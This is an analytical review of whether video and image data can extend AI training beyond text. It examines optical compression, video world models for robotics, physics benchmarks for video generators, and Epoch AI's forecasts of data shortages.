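DeepSeek-OCR compresses a 1024 × 1024 page into 256 visual tokens, and it can read smaller images with 100 or even 64. Wei and colleagues tested the two smaller settings on 100 English pages, comparing the model's transcription with the original:

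| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Precision with 100 visual tokens | Precision with 64 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 98.5% (6.7× compression) | 96.5% (10.5×) |
| 800–900 | 28 | 96.8% (8.5×) | 83.8% (13.2×) |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 91.5% (10.6×) | 79.3% (16.5×) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 87.1% (12.6×) | 59.1% (19.7×) |

The paper's main results are about 97% precision below tenfold compression and 60% at twentyfold, though the 60% figure comes from only four pages. Precision of 97% may be good enough for recalling an old conversation, but it means about one error in every 33 tokens, which could easily change a number or a name.

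Images may not be the best way to compress text. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) cites a 2025 system by Liu and Qiu in which a small language model compresses text directly into vectors and a larger one reads them. The system reached 98% accuracy at twentyfold compression. Much of the saving from images may therefore come from using vectors instead of a fixed vocabulary, which doesn't require turning the text into images first.

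Some applications need only the general meaning of a text. The encoder in *On the Design Fundamentals of Pixel Text Representation Learning* (2026) reads text as pixels and judges whether two passages mean the same thing. It matched CLIP, an older image encoder, with 118 of its 196 visual tokens. (The paper reports discarding 60% of the tokens, but keeping 118 of 196 discards only 40%.) Judging similarity is much easier than recovering every word. *RAGOCR* (2026) uses this difference by varying how strongly it compresses retrieved passages according to their relevance to a question.

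Models that reason before they answer may lose the saving again. Ge (2026), in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, gave five models long documents as text and as images and asked questions about them. Four were general-purpose models, for which the images needed 1.13 to 1.97 times fewer input tokens at settings that kept most of the accuracy. But the same models wrote 1.5 to 3.5 times as many output tokens, most of them while reasoning, and output tokens usually cost several times more. The images save money only if:

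(1 − 1/c)/(r − 1) > w × D/P

Here c is the compression of the input, r is the growth in output, P and D are the numbers of input and output tokens when the model reads text, and w is the price of an output token relative to an input token. For Kimi-K3 on QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles, the left side is 0.41 and the right side is about 0.24 when w is 5, so images cut the cost by 15%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the two sides are 0.23 and about 0.59, and images raised the cost by 26%. Accuracy fell for both models, from 95.1% to 92.0% for Kimi-K3 and from 92.7% to 88.2% for Qwen.

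Unreadable images don't fully explain the longer reasoning. Qwen could transcribe 98.7% of the words in the same pictures, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote 1.55 times as much even when the letters were so large that the images saved almost no tokens. When Ge had Kimi-K3 transcribe the images and then gave it the transcription as text, its accuracy and reasoning length returned to what they had been with the original text.

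## What models learn from video that text does not supply

Video could be worth training on even if it never lowers a model's text loss. Written descriptions leave out most of what a camera records, such as how far a pushed cup slides or when a hand starts to close around it. A model that predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action, is called a world model. Researchers have tested such models on navigation, robot control, visual puzzles and physics. Training on video has clearly helped robots, but video models still get much of the physics wrong. There is also hardly any evidence that what they learn carries over to language.

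### How prediction teaches motion

Suppose a model sees the start of a clip in which a ball rolls behind a box. To predict the rest, it has to estimate the ball's speed and direction and account for the fact that the ball still exists while hidden. Nobody needs to label the clip, because the later frames show what actually happens.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to more than 1 million hours of internet video, equal to about 0.04% of YouTube. An encoder processes the visible parts of a clip, and a second network, the predictor, estimates vectors for the hidden parts instead of their pixels. The target vectors come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which helps prevent a useless solution in which every part gets the same vector.

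The resulting encoder recognizes motion much better than encoders trained on still images. On Something-Something v2, a set of short clips of people handling objects, a classifier using V-JEPA 2's vectors was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 49.9% for SigLIP 2, the image encoder that Tong and colleagues used. On ImageNet photographs, where motion doesn't matter, SigLIP 2 was ahead by 88.0% to 84.6%. Part of V-JEPA 2's lead on the motion test may come from its training data, which included unlabelled clips from Something-Something v2.

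Adding more video improved accuracy modestly, and by less than enlarging the encoder or selecting better clips. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 point. Enlarging the encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5 points, and selecting better clips from one large YouTube collection added 1.4.

### Planning with video that records no actions

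A robot needs to know what will happen if it moves its arm to the left, but ordinary video doesn't record motor commands. Assran and colleagues therefore trained on video first and added actions later. They kept the encoder trained on video fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The recordings give the position of the robot's gripper in each frame, and the change in position between two frames serves as the action. The new predictor takes the current frame and an action and estimates the encoder's vectors for the next frame.

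To use this model, the researchers give the robot a picture of the goal. The robot then plans as follows:

1. It samples many possible actions and predicts the result of each.
2. It keeps the actions whose predicted results are closest to the goal picture, samples more actions like them, and repeats this several times.
3. It carries out the best action, looks at the scene again and makes a new plan.

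The group tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned from over a million robot recordings to imitate actions directly. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with actions | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
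| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The system succeeded far more often at placing the box than at just grasping it, although placing a box requires grasping it first. The placing tasks came with two extra pictures of intermediate steps, which probably explains much of the difference. The group also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Octo differs from V-JEPA 2 in both method and data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the million hours of video.

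A second comparison used Nvidia's Cosmos video generator, fine-tuned on the same robot recordings. Cosmos reached the target point in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. It took 4 minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. Predicting compact vectors may therefore work better for planning than generating whole pictures.

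Tong and colleagues attached actions more simply, by writing them as text. Each navigation example has four frames from a moving robot, a movement written as numbers, and the next frame. The model already handled text and images, so it needed no changes. They measured how far the path the model planned toward a goal image deviated from the true path.

One experiment started with 50 billion tokens of navigation data and compared the effects of adding another 50 billion tokens of different kinds of data. Raw video reduced the planning error most. More navigation data reduced it moderately, and ordinary text and image-text pairs also helped. This comes close to the test proposed at the start of this reference, because it compares equal numbers of video and text tokens on an ability other than language. By that test, video supplied something useful that the same amount of text did not.

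But doubling the navigation data may have been a weak alternative. At 256 tokens a frame, 50 billion tokens are about 195 million frames, far more than public collections of robot navigation usually contain. The second 50 billion therefore probably repeated many of the same scenes, and almost any fresh data might have helped more.

In another experiment, the group fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the navigation share from 0.1% to 25%. Planning improved little beyond about 1%, or 2 billion tokens. They conclude that the ability comes mostly from general training and needs little specialized data. But when they reduced the navigation data, they replaced it partly with YouTube clips paired with another model's written descriptions of the physical action. These clips also teach how actions change a scene, so the result doesn't show that 1% would be enough if all the other video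 were raw.

The same model also responded to instructions such as "get out of the shadow!", which are unlike the numerical movements in its navigation data. The group gives these as examples, without a success rate.

### Robots that learn from first-person human video

Videos from head-mounted cameras show hands at work from roughly the viewpoint of a robot's own camera. Software can estimate the hands' movements, which the videos don't record as numbers. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Nvidia, did this for most of its 20,854 hours of video. One program works out how the camera moved, and another locates 21 points on each hand. Removing the camera's movement leaves the wrist's movement. A further program converts the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The model then learns to predict these movements from the picture and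 a written instruction.

The group gave the trained models a few robot demonstrations and tested them on five difficult tasks, including separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. Models that learned wrist movements but not finger movements did poorly on every task and often gripped tools too weakly.

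The model could also learn a new task from a single robot demonstration, but only after an intermediate stage with 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings made in matching scenes. After that stage and 100 human demonstrations of the new task, it folded a shirt in 88% of trials and unscrewed bottle caps in 55%. Leaving out either the large video collection or the matched recordings made it fail.

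Zheng and colleagues fitted the error in predicting human hand movements with a simple formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the predicted error would then fall below zero after about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Even then, the predicted error reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend must flatten before that point.

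*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest published curve for success at whole tasks. The researchers collected 104,000 hours of first-person video, mostly from the internet, and kept 50,000 after removing clips with hidden hands, unreliable tracking or long inactivity. Their model predicts future frames and hand movements together. After pretraining, it learned 50 simulated two-armed tasks from 50 robot demonstrations each. The researchers tested it in the original scenes, in scenes with new backgrounds and table surfaces, and in scenes where the lighting, clutter and table height also changed.

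In the original scenes, human video made almost no difference, and success stayed between 87% and 89%. In changed scenes it made a large one:

| Hours of first-person video | New backgrounds | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

The first 100 hours raised success with new backgrounds by 20 points, and the next 49,900 hours raised it by 24. From 100 hours upward, each tenfold increase in hours adds about the same number of points. Each additional hour therefore adds less than the one before, although Zheng and colleagues describe a similar trend as showing "no evidence of diminishing returns".

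With all the changes, a tenfold increase in video adds about 8 percentage points to the success rate. Raising success from 43% to 90% by adding video alone would take over 40 billion hours, about 18 times as much as YouTube holds. Better designs and robot data are far more efficient ways to improve success. The group's finished model, trained on the same 50,000 hours, scored 68.9% in randomized scenes, and a version also trained on robot recordings scored 84.6%.

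The 50,000-hour model used batches 16 times as large as the 100-hour model, so the curve reflects much more compute as well as more data. Ma and colleagues justify this by arguing that small collections stop helping early and that further training on them can make models worse. Every model also started from Wan2.2, a video generator that had already learned from a large general collection. Even the model given no first-person video had therefore learned from other video, so the table measures only what first-person footage added.

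Variety mattered as well as length. The group built two series of datasets from the same 5,000 hours. Every dataset in the first series covered all 2,288 tasks, while the smaller datasets in the second covered fewer, down to 62 at 100 hours. Success rose more steeply with length in the second series, which the group takes as a reason to increase variety and length together. Both series end at the same 5,000 hours, so the steeper rise mainly means that the narrow datasets did worse than varied ones of the same length.

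### Whether raw video is enough for robots

Estimating hand movements is difficult, so developers would have much more usable data if raw video worked just as well. Ma and colleagues tested this with 1,000 hours of video. One model learned only to predict frames, and a second also learned to predict hand movements for about half of the footage. After the same amount of training, the second model succeeded in 34.8% of trials with new backgrounds, compared with 13.0% for the first. Further training widened the gap, because the frames-only model barely improved.

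The accuracy of the hand data matters too. Datasets measure hand positions from different reference points. When the group converted all the positions to one system, success with new backgrounds rose from 43.2% to 52.2% without any new footage.

*Ego4WAM* (2026) reports a better result for raw video. Predicting frames from about 15,000 hours of first-person video improved a robot model's scores without any human action labels. The study used 15 times as much video as the other one, and the models and robot tests also differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Hand labels probably make each hour of human video more useful, but most YouTube videos don't show hands clearly enough to be labelled this way.

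Human video can also compete with robot recordings, which are much more expensive to collect. In *HumanScale* (2026), Ma and colleagues compared equal hours of each and reported that human video led to a lower error in predicting robot actions, especially on tasks missing from the final robot training. But a lower error doesn't guarantee that a robot completes more tasks. Ma and colleagues also note that some other groups found small or inconsistent benefits from human video.

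In tests on physical robots, training on human video raised success rates, but the robots still failed most attempts at tasks for which they had no demonstrations. When robots were trained on demonstrations of four tasks and then tested with a different tablecloth and lighting, human video raised their average success rate from 2.5% to 67.5%. In 20 tasks without demonstrations, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised the success rate from 20.0% to 30.5%.

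These robot studies all use little data compared with language models. Sampled at one frame a second, 50,000 hours of video would give 46 billion visual tokens, and this footage is only 0.002% of YouTube by length. Ma and colleagues cite a system, Dyna-2, that used a million hours and also improved steadily. Robot learning could therefore use much more video than it has so far, but it mostly needs clear views of people handling objects, which are a small part of what people upload.

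### Visual puzzles that Veo 3 was not trained on

Google trained Veo 3 to generate videos from written prompts and pictures. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it could also solve visual problems it had not been trained to solve. The researchers gave it a starting picture and an instruction, then checked whether the video it generated contained a solution. For a maze, the instruction was to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one.

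A Google DeepMind group generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks judged by eye and 7 scored more systematically. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove backgrounds, complete symmetrical patterns and show how some objects float. It found a valid path within ten attempts in 78% of 5 × 5 mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, announced about half a year earlier.

Success within ten attempts is a generous measure, because a model with only a 14% chance of solving each maze on a single attempt would also reach 78%. A correct video among the ten is useful in practice only if something can pick it out. For many of the informal tasks, the group took any success in 12 attempts as a sign that the model has the ability, and a high success rate as a sign that it is reliable.

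Veo 3's performance depended heavily on the prompt. Rewording it changed the model's single-attempt score on one symmetry test by 64 percentage points. The model also separated objects better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, scoring 0.74 rather than 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest this is because green screens are common in video. If so, Veo 3's skill at a task depends partly on how closely the task resembles its training data.

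Google's system uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before Veo 3 receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the language model probably solved some of the tasks, such as Sudoku. But when they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the pictures for key tasks, it couldn't reliably solve mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation, so the video model probably solved those itself.

Text was sometimes the better format for the same problem. Given small mazes as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more of them than Veo 3 did, though it fell behind on 9 × 9 mazes. Specialized vision programs were also better than Veo 3 at finding edges and outlining objects. Veo 3 can do an impressive range of tasks it was not trained on, but they are all visual tasks.

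### Realistic video with the wrong physics

A video can look convincing and still show something impossible. *Physion-Eval* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had experts examine videos from five leading generators, each based on a real recording of a physical process. They found at least one physical error in 83.3% of videos with an outside viewpoint and 93.5% of first-person videos. The higher first-person rate is a concern for robotics, which depends on that viewpoint. But these figures count any video with a visible error, so they don't measure how serious the errors were.

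More recent tests measure the motion. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 tasks in which a simple ratio can be used to check whether the motion is right. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at its starting height should reach a maximum height of a quarter of the horizontal distance. This ratio does not depend on the ball's speed or the strength of gravity, so a program can check it in pixels without knowing the scale of the scene.

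Each video gets up to 15 points for showing the required objects and events consistently and up to 85 for the physics. If the first part falls below a threshold, the physics earns nothing. The best of the eight models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76 out of 100 in October 2026. MiniMax-H3 came second with 54.89, and Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, from a series built for robots and other physical applications, scored 42.46. Results varied enormously between tasks:

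| Task | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 0.0 |
| Ball thrown at 45 degrees | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| Free fall | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Collision of equal masses | 26.1 | 5.0 |
| Melting ice that contains a stone | 15.0 | 0.0 |

In the free-fall test, every video passed the consistency check, so the ball was visible and fell, but the average score was only 26.6. A falling ball should cover a distance proportional to the square of the time, but the models mostly produced a different motion. The connected-vessels test is easier because the water levels only have to end up equal, which a model can get right by reproducing a familiar picture.

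The low scores don't seem to come from a faulty measuring program. Gao and colleagues ran the program on 480 simple animations that obey the laws, and their physics scores averaged 97.5. But generated videos are harder to measure than clean animations. On pairs of generated videos, the program's ranking matched a human judge's 52% of the time, while two humans' rankings matched 57% of the time. The scores are therefore better for showing large failures than for ranking models with similar scores.

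A video model's errors may mean that it has learned a rule imperfectly or that it is copying similar cases. A 2024 experiment by Kang and colleagues, summarized in *What Happens Next?* (2025), tested this with simple two-dimensional scenes of moving and colliding objects. Larger models did better on motions like those in training and on new combinations of familiar elements, but their motion was still inaccurate outside the range they had trained on. A model that had learned the law of motion would be accurate there too, because the law applies at every speed. The result suggests that video models rely heavily on similar examples, at least in small, controlled settings.

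Researchers who favour world models can answer that, with enough video, fewer situations fall outside the training range, so a model could be useful without knowing the exact rule. That is plausible for household tasks, but progress would then depend on covering ever more situations, which fits the slow logarithmic gains in the robot studies.

A robot also doesn't need a perfect forecast. V-JEPA 2's planner gets a new observation after every action, so it can correct small errors before they accumulate. This works less well for long tasks, and Assran and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy falls as the model predicts further ahead. V-JEPA 2 doesn't generate pictures, so physics tests of generated videos don't directly measure what it has learned.

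Wiedemer and colleagues point instead to how quickly the generators improve, citing Veo 3's gains over Veo 2 on mazes. Physics scores may rise just as quickly, but the benchmarks use different tasks and models, so their results can't be combined to show a trend. In the latest results, the best models still fail many tests of school-level physics.

### Whether the gains reach language, mathematics or code

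Some of what models learn from video carries over to other visual tasks. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and each of the others on 20 billion such tokens plus 80 billion tokens of either raw video, image-text pairs or plain text. After the same fine-tuning, all the models trained on mixed data, including the one with raw video, answered questions about images better than the first. Unlabelled video therefore helped a model answer questions in words, but only questions about images.

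Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's video-trained encoder to a language model, using 88.5 million images and videos with accompanying text. The combined model, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 84.0%, a record for its size, on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. The video training improved the language model's visual understanding, but the test doesn't measure whether the model also reasons or writes better on tasks without images or video.

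None of these studies reports a measured gain in mathematics or code from learning to predict video. Tong and colleagues include MathVista, a collection of mathematics problems with pictures, among the 16 image benchmarks they average, but a higher average doesn't show that the mathematics improved. Even a gain on MathVista could come just from reading diagrams more accurately. Training on raw video also left text loss almost unchanged in their study.

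A larger experiment doesn't settle the question either. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a successor to Emu3 trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly frames and transcripts from internet videos. DeepSeek used only about three times as many tokens for its larger V4 model, so it is possible to train on video at close to the scale of text. But any improvement in language could come from the transcripts rather than the frames.

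In physics, these abilities can be quite separate. A language model can learn from textbooks that distance in free fall grows with the square of time, and use the formula correctly, without predicting a single video frame. Video generators have been trained on many falling objects and still get the motion wrong. Knowing the formula also doesn't make a model good at judging what it sees. Gao and colleagues cite figures from another benchmark in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos but only 64.6% of those about their physics.

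One model can use these abilities in many visual and physical tasks, but they are narrower than the gains developers got from more text, which improved writing, reasoning and programming together. The closest result to such a broad gain is the improvement in text-only spatial reasoning that Wu and colleagues found, which came from still images in models that learned to predict only words.

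## Forecasts that video will drive the next gains

Forecasters draw different conclusions from much the same facts about text and video. Some expect images and video to keep language models improving once text runs short. Others expect video to produce a different kind of AI, regardless of how much text is available. Researchers who doubt both forecasts usually expect more from synthetic data, reinforcement learning or more efficient training.

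### How Epoch AI's verdict changed

In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that the stocks of images and video were "not large enough to prevent a data bottleneck". Two months later, Epoch AI expected visual data to contribute moderately and thought developers could probably find enough data to keep scaling until 2030. By September 2025, Epoch AI was calling the data problem "surmountable" with synthetic and multimodal data.

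The August study was more optimistic than the June study, even though it estimated a smaller stock of images and video, equivalent to about 440 trillion text tokens rather than 1,650 trillion. Their conclusions differed because they addressed different questions. In June, Villalobos and colleagues asked whether visual data could keep up with training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, even a source three times as large as the text on the indexed web would last less than two years. The August study examined whether there would be enough data for a training run of a certain size by a certain date.

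Its argument, with the token requirement and the final total worked out from its own rule of 20 tokens per parameter, runs as follows:

1. Training compute grows about 4-fold a year, which would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030.
2. A compute-optimal run of that size needs about 820 trillion tokens.
3. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a run of 8 × 10^28 FLOP. (Epoch AI assumed that the losses from filtering and the gains from repetition cancel out.)
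4. Images and video add about 440 trillion, and the total of 940 trillion is enough for 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP.

The August forecast's conclusion hardly depends on images or video. Epoch AI also expected the stock of text to grow by 50% by 2030, to 750 trillion tokens, which alone would allow a training run of 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP. The forecast is therefore weak evidence for the value of video, even if its conversion rate is right.

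Epoch AI's full range for the largest training run that data would allow was 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a spread of more than 3,000 times. The ranges for electrical power (2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30) and chip production (1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30) were much narrower. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. It called data the most uncertain limit and warned that multimodal data might do little to improve reasoning.

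Epoch AI's 2025 estimate was much higher. Its report said that multimodal data might increase the public stock tenfold or more, based on assumptions taken from existing tokenizers. The report doesn't show the calculation, but increasing the stock from 500 trillion tokens to 5,000 trillion would take 4,500 trillion visual tokens, or 225 for each of the 20 trillion images and seconds of video assumed in 2024. The central rate in 2024 was 22, and a common encoder produces 256 tokens for one frame. So Epoch AI probably changed the conversion rate from an estimate of how compactly a picture can be stored to a count of the tokens a model has to process.

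| Date | Images and video, in text tokens | Tokens per image or second | Synthetic data | Verdict on images and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1,650 trillion | 30 per image, apparently 10 per second | Promising, but not in the forecast | Too small to prevent a bottleneck |
| August 2024 | 440 trillion | 22 | Left out of the estimate | A moderate contribution |
| September 2025 | 4,500 trillion or more (implied) | 225 or more (implied) | A main remedy | One of two ways around a shortage |

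Epoch AI said the tenfold figure depended on matching gains in ability. It noted that models still did worse than people on visual questions simpler than the text questions the models could answer. It therefore expected developers to use much more multimodal data in the near term, but was unsure whether they would continue after that.

The change in Epoch AI's view of synthetic data matters more. In 2024 it left synthetic data out of its estimate because the evidence was mixed. A year later, in the summary accompanying its report *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI argued that public text would last until at least 2027 and that reasoning models had made the usefulness of synthetic data "better-established". That argument doesn't mention images or video, so Epoch AI could keep most of its optimism about data even if visual tokens turned out to be useless for training.

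### The case for learning from the world directly

Yann LeCun is one of the four senior authors of the March 2026 study by Tong and colleagues, which opens with the case for video. Text, they write, is "a lossy compression of reality". They compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know the world only from shadows on a wall. Their argument has these parts:

1. Written language leaves out much of the physics, geometry and causality of the world.
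2. Good text is finite and nearly exhausted.
3. Video is plentiful, and developers have barely used it.
4. A model can learn from video without getting worse at language.
5. Developers should therefore give vision the same standing as language, and models trained this way can come to understand the physical world.

The first premise is true, although video loses information too. A camera doesn't record how heavy a box is or why someone moved it, but a written account often does. How much the information missing from text matters depends on the task, and a robot that pours water needs it far more than a program that drafts contracts.

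Tong and colleagues support their second premise, that text is "nearly exhausted", by citing Ilya Sutskever rather than a measurement of the text stock. Published training sets are still only about a tenth of the effective stock, so "nearly exhausted" is too strong unless it refers to the best and most accessible text. But the argument doesn't need this premise, because if video teaches something that text can't, developers should want it even with unlimited text.

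Video is plentiful, but developers may not have enough compute to train on the amounts the theory implies. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that, under their scaling law for dense models, training a 1-trillion-parameter model on enough visual data would take more compute and data than developers now use to pretrain language models. The earlier doubts about extrapolating that law apply here too, but if it holds, developers would run short of compute long before they ran short of YouTube videos.

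The fourth premise holds for text that resembles the training data, with a small loss on other text. The argument is weakest in the step from this premise to the conclusion. Tong and colleagues showed that raw video helps a model plan a robot's path, and the robot studies described earlier found gains in handling objects. Those results support the claim that video teaches useful prediction, but they fall far short of showing general physical understanding, and the video generators' poor scores on free fall are evidence against it.

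LeCun's own programme departs further from language models. In November 2025 he announced that he would leave Meta to start a company. He said it would aim to build systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, and can reason and plan complex sequences of actions. The company, AMI Labs, works on world models instead of larger language models, and V-JEPA 2, from his former laboratory at Meta, is a good guide to the approach. Such a system could succeed without lowering text loss. Its success would confirm that video gives models a different kind of ability, but would leave open whether video can replace text.

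In 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a narrower forecast. They expected video models to become general-purpose systems for vision, much as language models did for text. Veo 3 did better than Veo 2 on mazes, which fits that forecast. The forecast again concerns visual tasks and doesn't depend on any benefit to language.

### Forecasts that favour other sources

Sutskever made his remark about "peak data" in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He argued that pretraining as the field then practised it would end, because computing power keeps growing but the data doesn't, since there is only one internet. The successors he discussed were agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), synthetic data and more computation when a model answers.

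In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he put more weight on the learning method. He described the years since 2020 as an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research, and said that models generalize much worse than people do. A person can learn a skill from far fewer examples than a model needs. If that is the main problem, a large new supply of data would not fix it, and a method that learns more from each example would help more than all the video on YouTube. Nobody has yet published such a method for frontier models, so this approach, like LeCun's programme, is still unproven.

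Villalobos and colleagues also rated synthetic data among the most promising ways around a shortage of text. OpenAI's models reportedly generated about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is more than most published training sets contain. The difficulty is quality, because models trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose the variety of human writing. Mixing in human text reduces this problem, and in mathematics and programming a checker can discard wrong answers.

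In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated what synthetic data would cost. Suppose a developer has a model with N parameters and wants to train a new one with ten times as much compute. Under compute-optimal scaling, the new model has √10 × N, or about 3.2N, parameters. The old model can write text of the quality the new one needs if it reasons step by step, which takes about ten times as much computation per token. The costs for each token are then:

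- writing it: 10 × 2N = 20N FLOP
- training on it: 6 × 3.2N ≈ 19N FLOP

Synthetic data would thus roughly double the compute for a training run. If each visual token is worth 0.1 text tokens, replacing one text token would take ten visual tokens and about ten times the compute. But Epoch AI called its estimate for synthetic data very speculative, because nobody had then shown that the method works for pretraining at the frontier. If the checker makes mistakes, extra compute also eventually stops improving the data.

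More efficient training could have a similar effect. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude (95% interval 0.1 to 0.8). Because compute-optimal data grows with the square root of compute, this is like multiplying the data supply by 1.6 each year, which would offset about half of the historical growth in demand. This may overstate the benefit, because nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from learning more from each token and how much from using hardware or parameters better.

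Advocates of video can reasonably reply that a model that writes its own training data works from what it has already learned. Epoch AI grants that important abilities may lie outside that knowledge. Checking answers helps in mathematics, but no program can check a claim about how wet clay behaves without evidence from the world. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from sensory observation or experiments to surpass human knowledge of the real world. Recorded video only partly meets that need, because a model can't use it to collect new evidence on a particular question, as a robot or laboratory could by running its own tests.

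### Comparing the forecasts with events

The expected pressure on developers to turn to video has not appeared in the public figures. Published training sets have stayed roughly the same size since 2025, although Epoch AI estimated that they had previously grown 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI had written that growth might slow as developers moved compute into training models to reason, which needs much less human data.

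Progress on difficult text problems didn't slow with it. FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks Epoch AI discussed in 2025, is a set of hard math problems whose answers a program can check. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 and several times as high by early 2026.

People who favour synthetic data and reinforcement learning expected this kind of gain, because the problems are written and the answers are easy to check. The gain doesn't prove that they were right about the cause. Most developers of leading closed models don't publish their data mixtures, so outsiders can't tell how much video or how many images such a model was trained on, or what it would have scored without them. A model that accepts pictures must have learned from some, but they may not have improved its mathematics. A company might also keep useful visual data secret, so its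 silence doesn't show that the data had no effect.

The evidence from open models is only slightly better. Zhang and colleagues' page images are full of text, and Emu3.5 learned from transcripts as well as video frames, so neither shows that ordinary footage improves a model's language ability.

The share of visual data in training sets would be a useful sign if more developers reported it. In 2024, Epoch AI found that images made up 37% of the data for Meta's Chameleon, 17% for Alibaba's Qwen-VL and allegedly 15% for GPT-4. Those shares are large enough to teach a model to interpret pictures, but Epoch AI argued that visual data would have to far outweigh text to extend the supply of training data substantially. The forecast that video can replace text would gain strong support if a leading developer trained a model mostly on video and it beat a text-only model with the same compute on text-only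 tests, but no developer has published such a result.

### How the value of a visual token changes a timeline

A forecaster can work out how much is at stake by assuming a text-equivalent value and recalculating the date when text runs short. The table below uses only YouTube, because its size is the best established:

- The effective stock of text is 300 trillion tokens.
- Ten years of YouTube uploads, at 256 visual tokens a second, come to 2,420 trillion tokens.
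- A fifth of the video survives filtering, and developers train on it three times at full value, as in the rough check for text. That leaves 1,450 trillion visual tokens.
- Training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, and models have 20 parameters' worth of data in the usual sense: 20 text tokens, or their equivalent, per parameter.

| Text tokens per visual token | Total stock in text tokens | Delay in the shortage | Text-only run with the same result | Compute the mixed run needs |
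|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 trillion | none | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | no reason to add video |
| 0.1 | 445 trillion | 5 months | 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 1 | 1,750 trillion | 2 years | 9.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 9.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

Epoch AI's 2024 rate of 22 text tokens a second is about 0.09 text tokens per visual token, close to the middle row of the same table. The rate implied by its 2025 tenfold figure is about 0.9, close to the bottom row. Much of the difference between forecasting a moderate contribution and an ample supply therefore comes from the assumed rate, which no experiment behind either forecast had measured.

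If the value is 0, the forecaster should leave video out of the estimate for text and keep the median date of 2028. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could keep training larger models on the same text for another three to six years after that, with shrinking gains, before reaching a plateau. Synthetic data and better methods would add to those gains.

A value of 0.1 should barely change the forecast, because five months is little compared with an 80% interval that runs from 2026 to 2032. The mixed run would also need about four times as much compute as a text-only run with the same result, if the extra text existed. A developer with that much compute would do better to train a larger model on the text alone, because adding 1% more parameters takes about 1% more compute, while getting the equivalent of 1% more text from video takes 10% more.

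Video would become the better choice only once the gain from adding parameters had fallen to a tenth of its initial level. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 for model size, this happens when the model is nearly 900 times larger and training takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. That is a hundred times the largest run Epoch AI thought likely to be feasible by 2030. Other fitted constants could lower the threshold about tenfold, but it would still be about ten times that run.

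With a value of 1, the shortage would come two years later, and the data would support a run 34 times as large as text alone could. Such a run would need more than four times the compute that Epoch AI expected to be feasible in 2030, so power and chips would limit developers before data did. Images and video from other sites would add to the supply.

All three rows assume that the value stays the same no matter how much video a developer adds. In the July study by Wu and colleagues, each further batch of multimodal data saved less text than the one before, even at ratios of 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token or less. The table assumes nearly five visual tokens per text token, so its delays for values of 0.1 and 1 are probably too long. If training sets stay near their present size, the delays hardly matter, because text would last for many years anyway.

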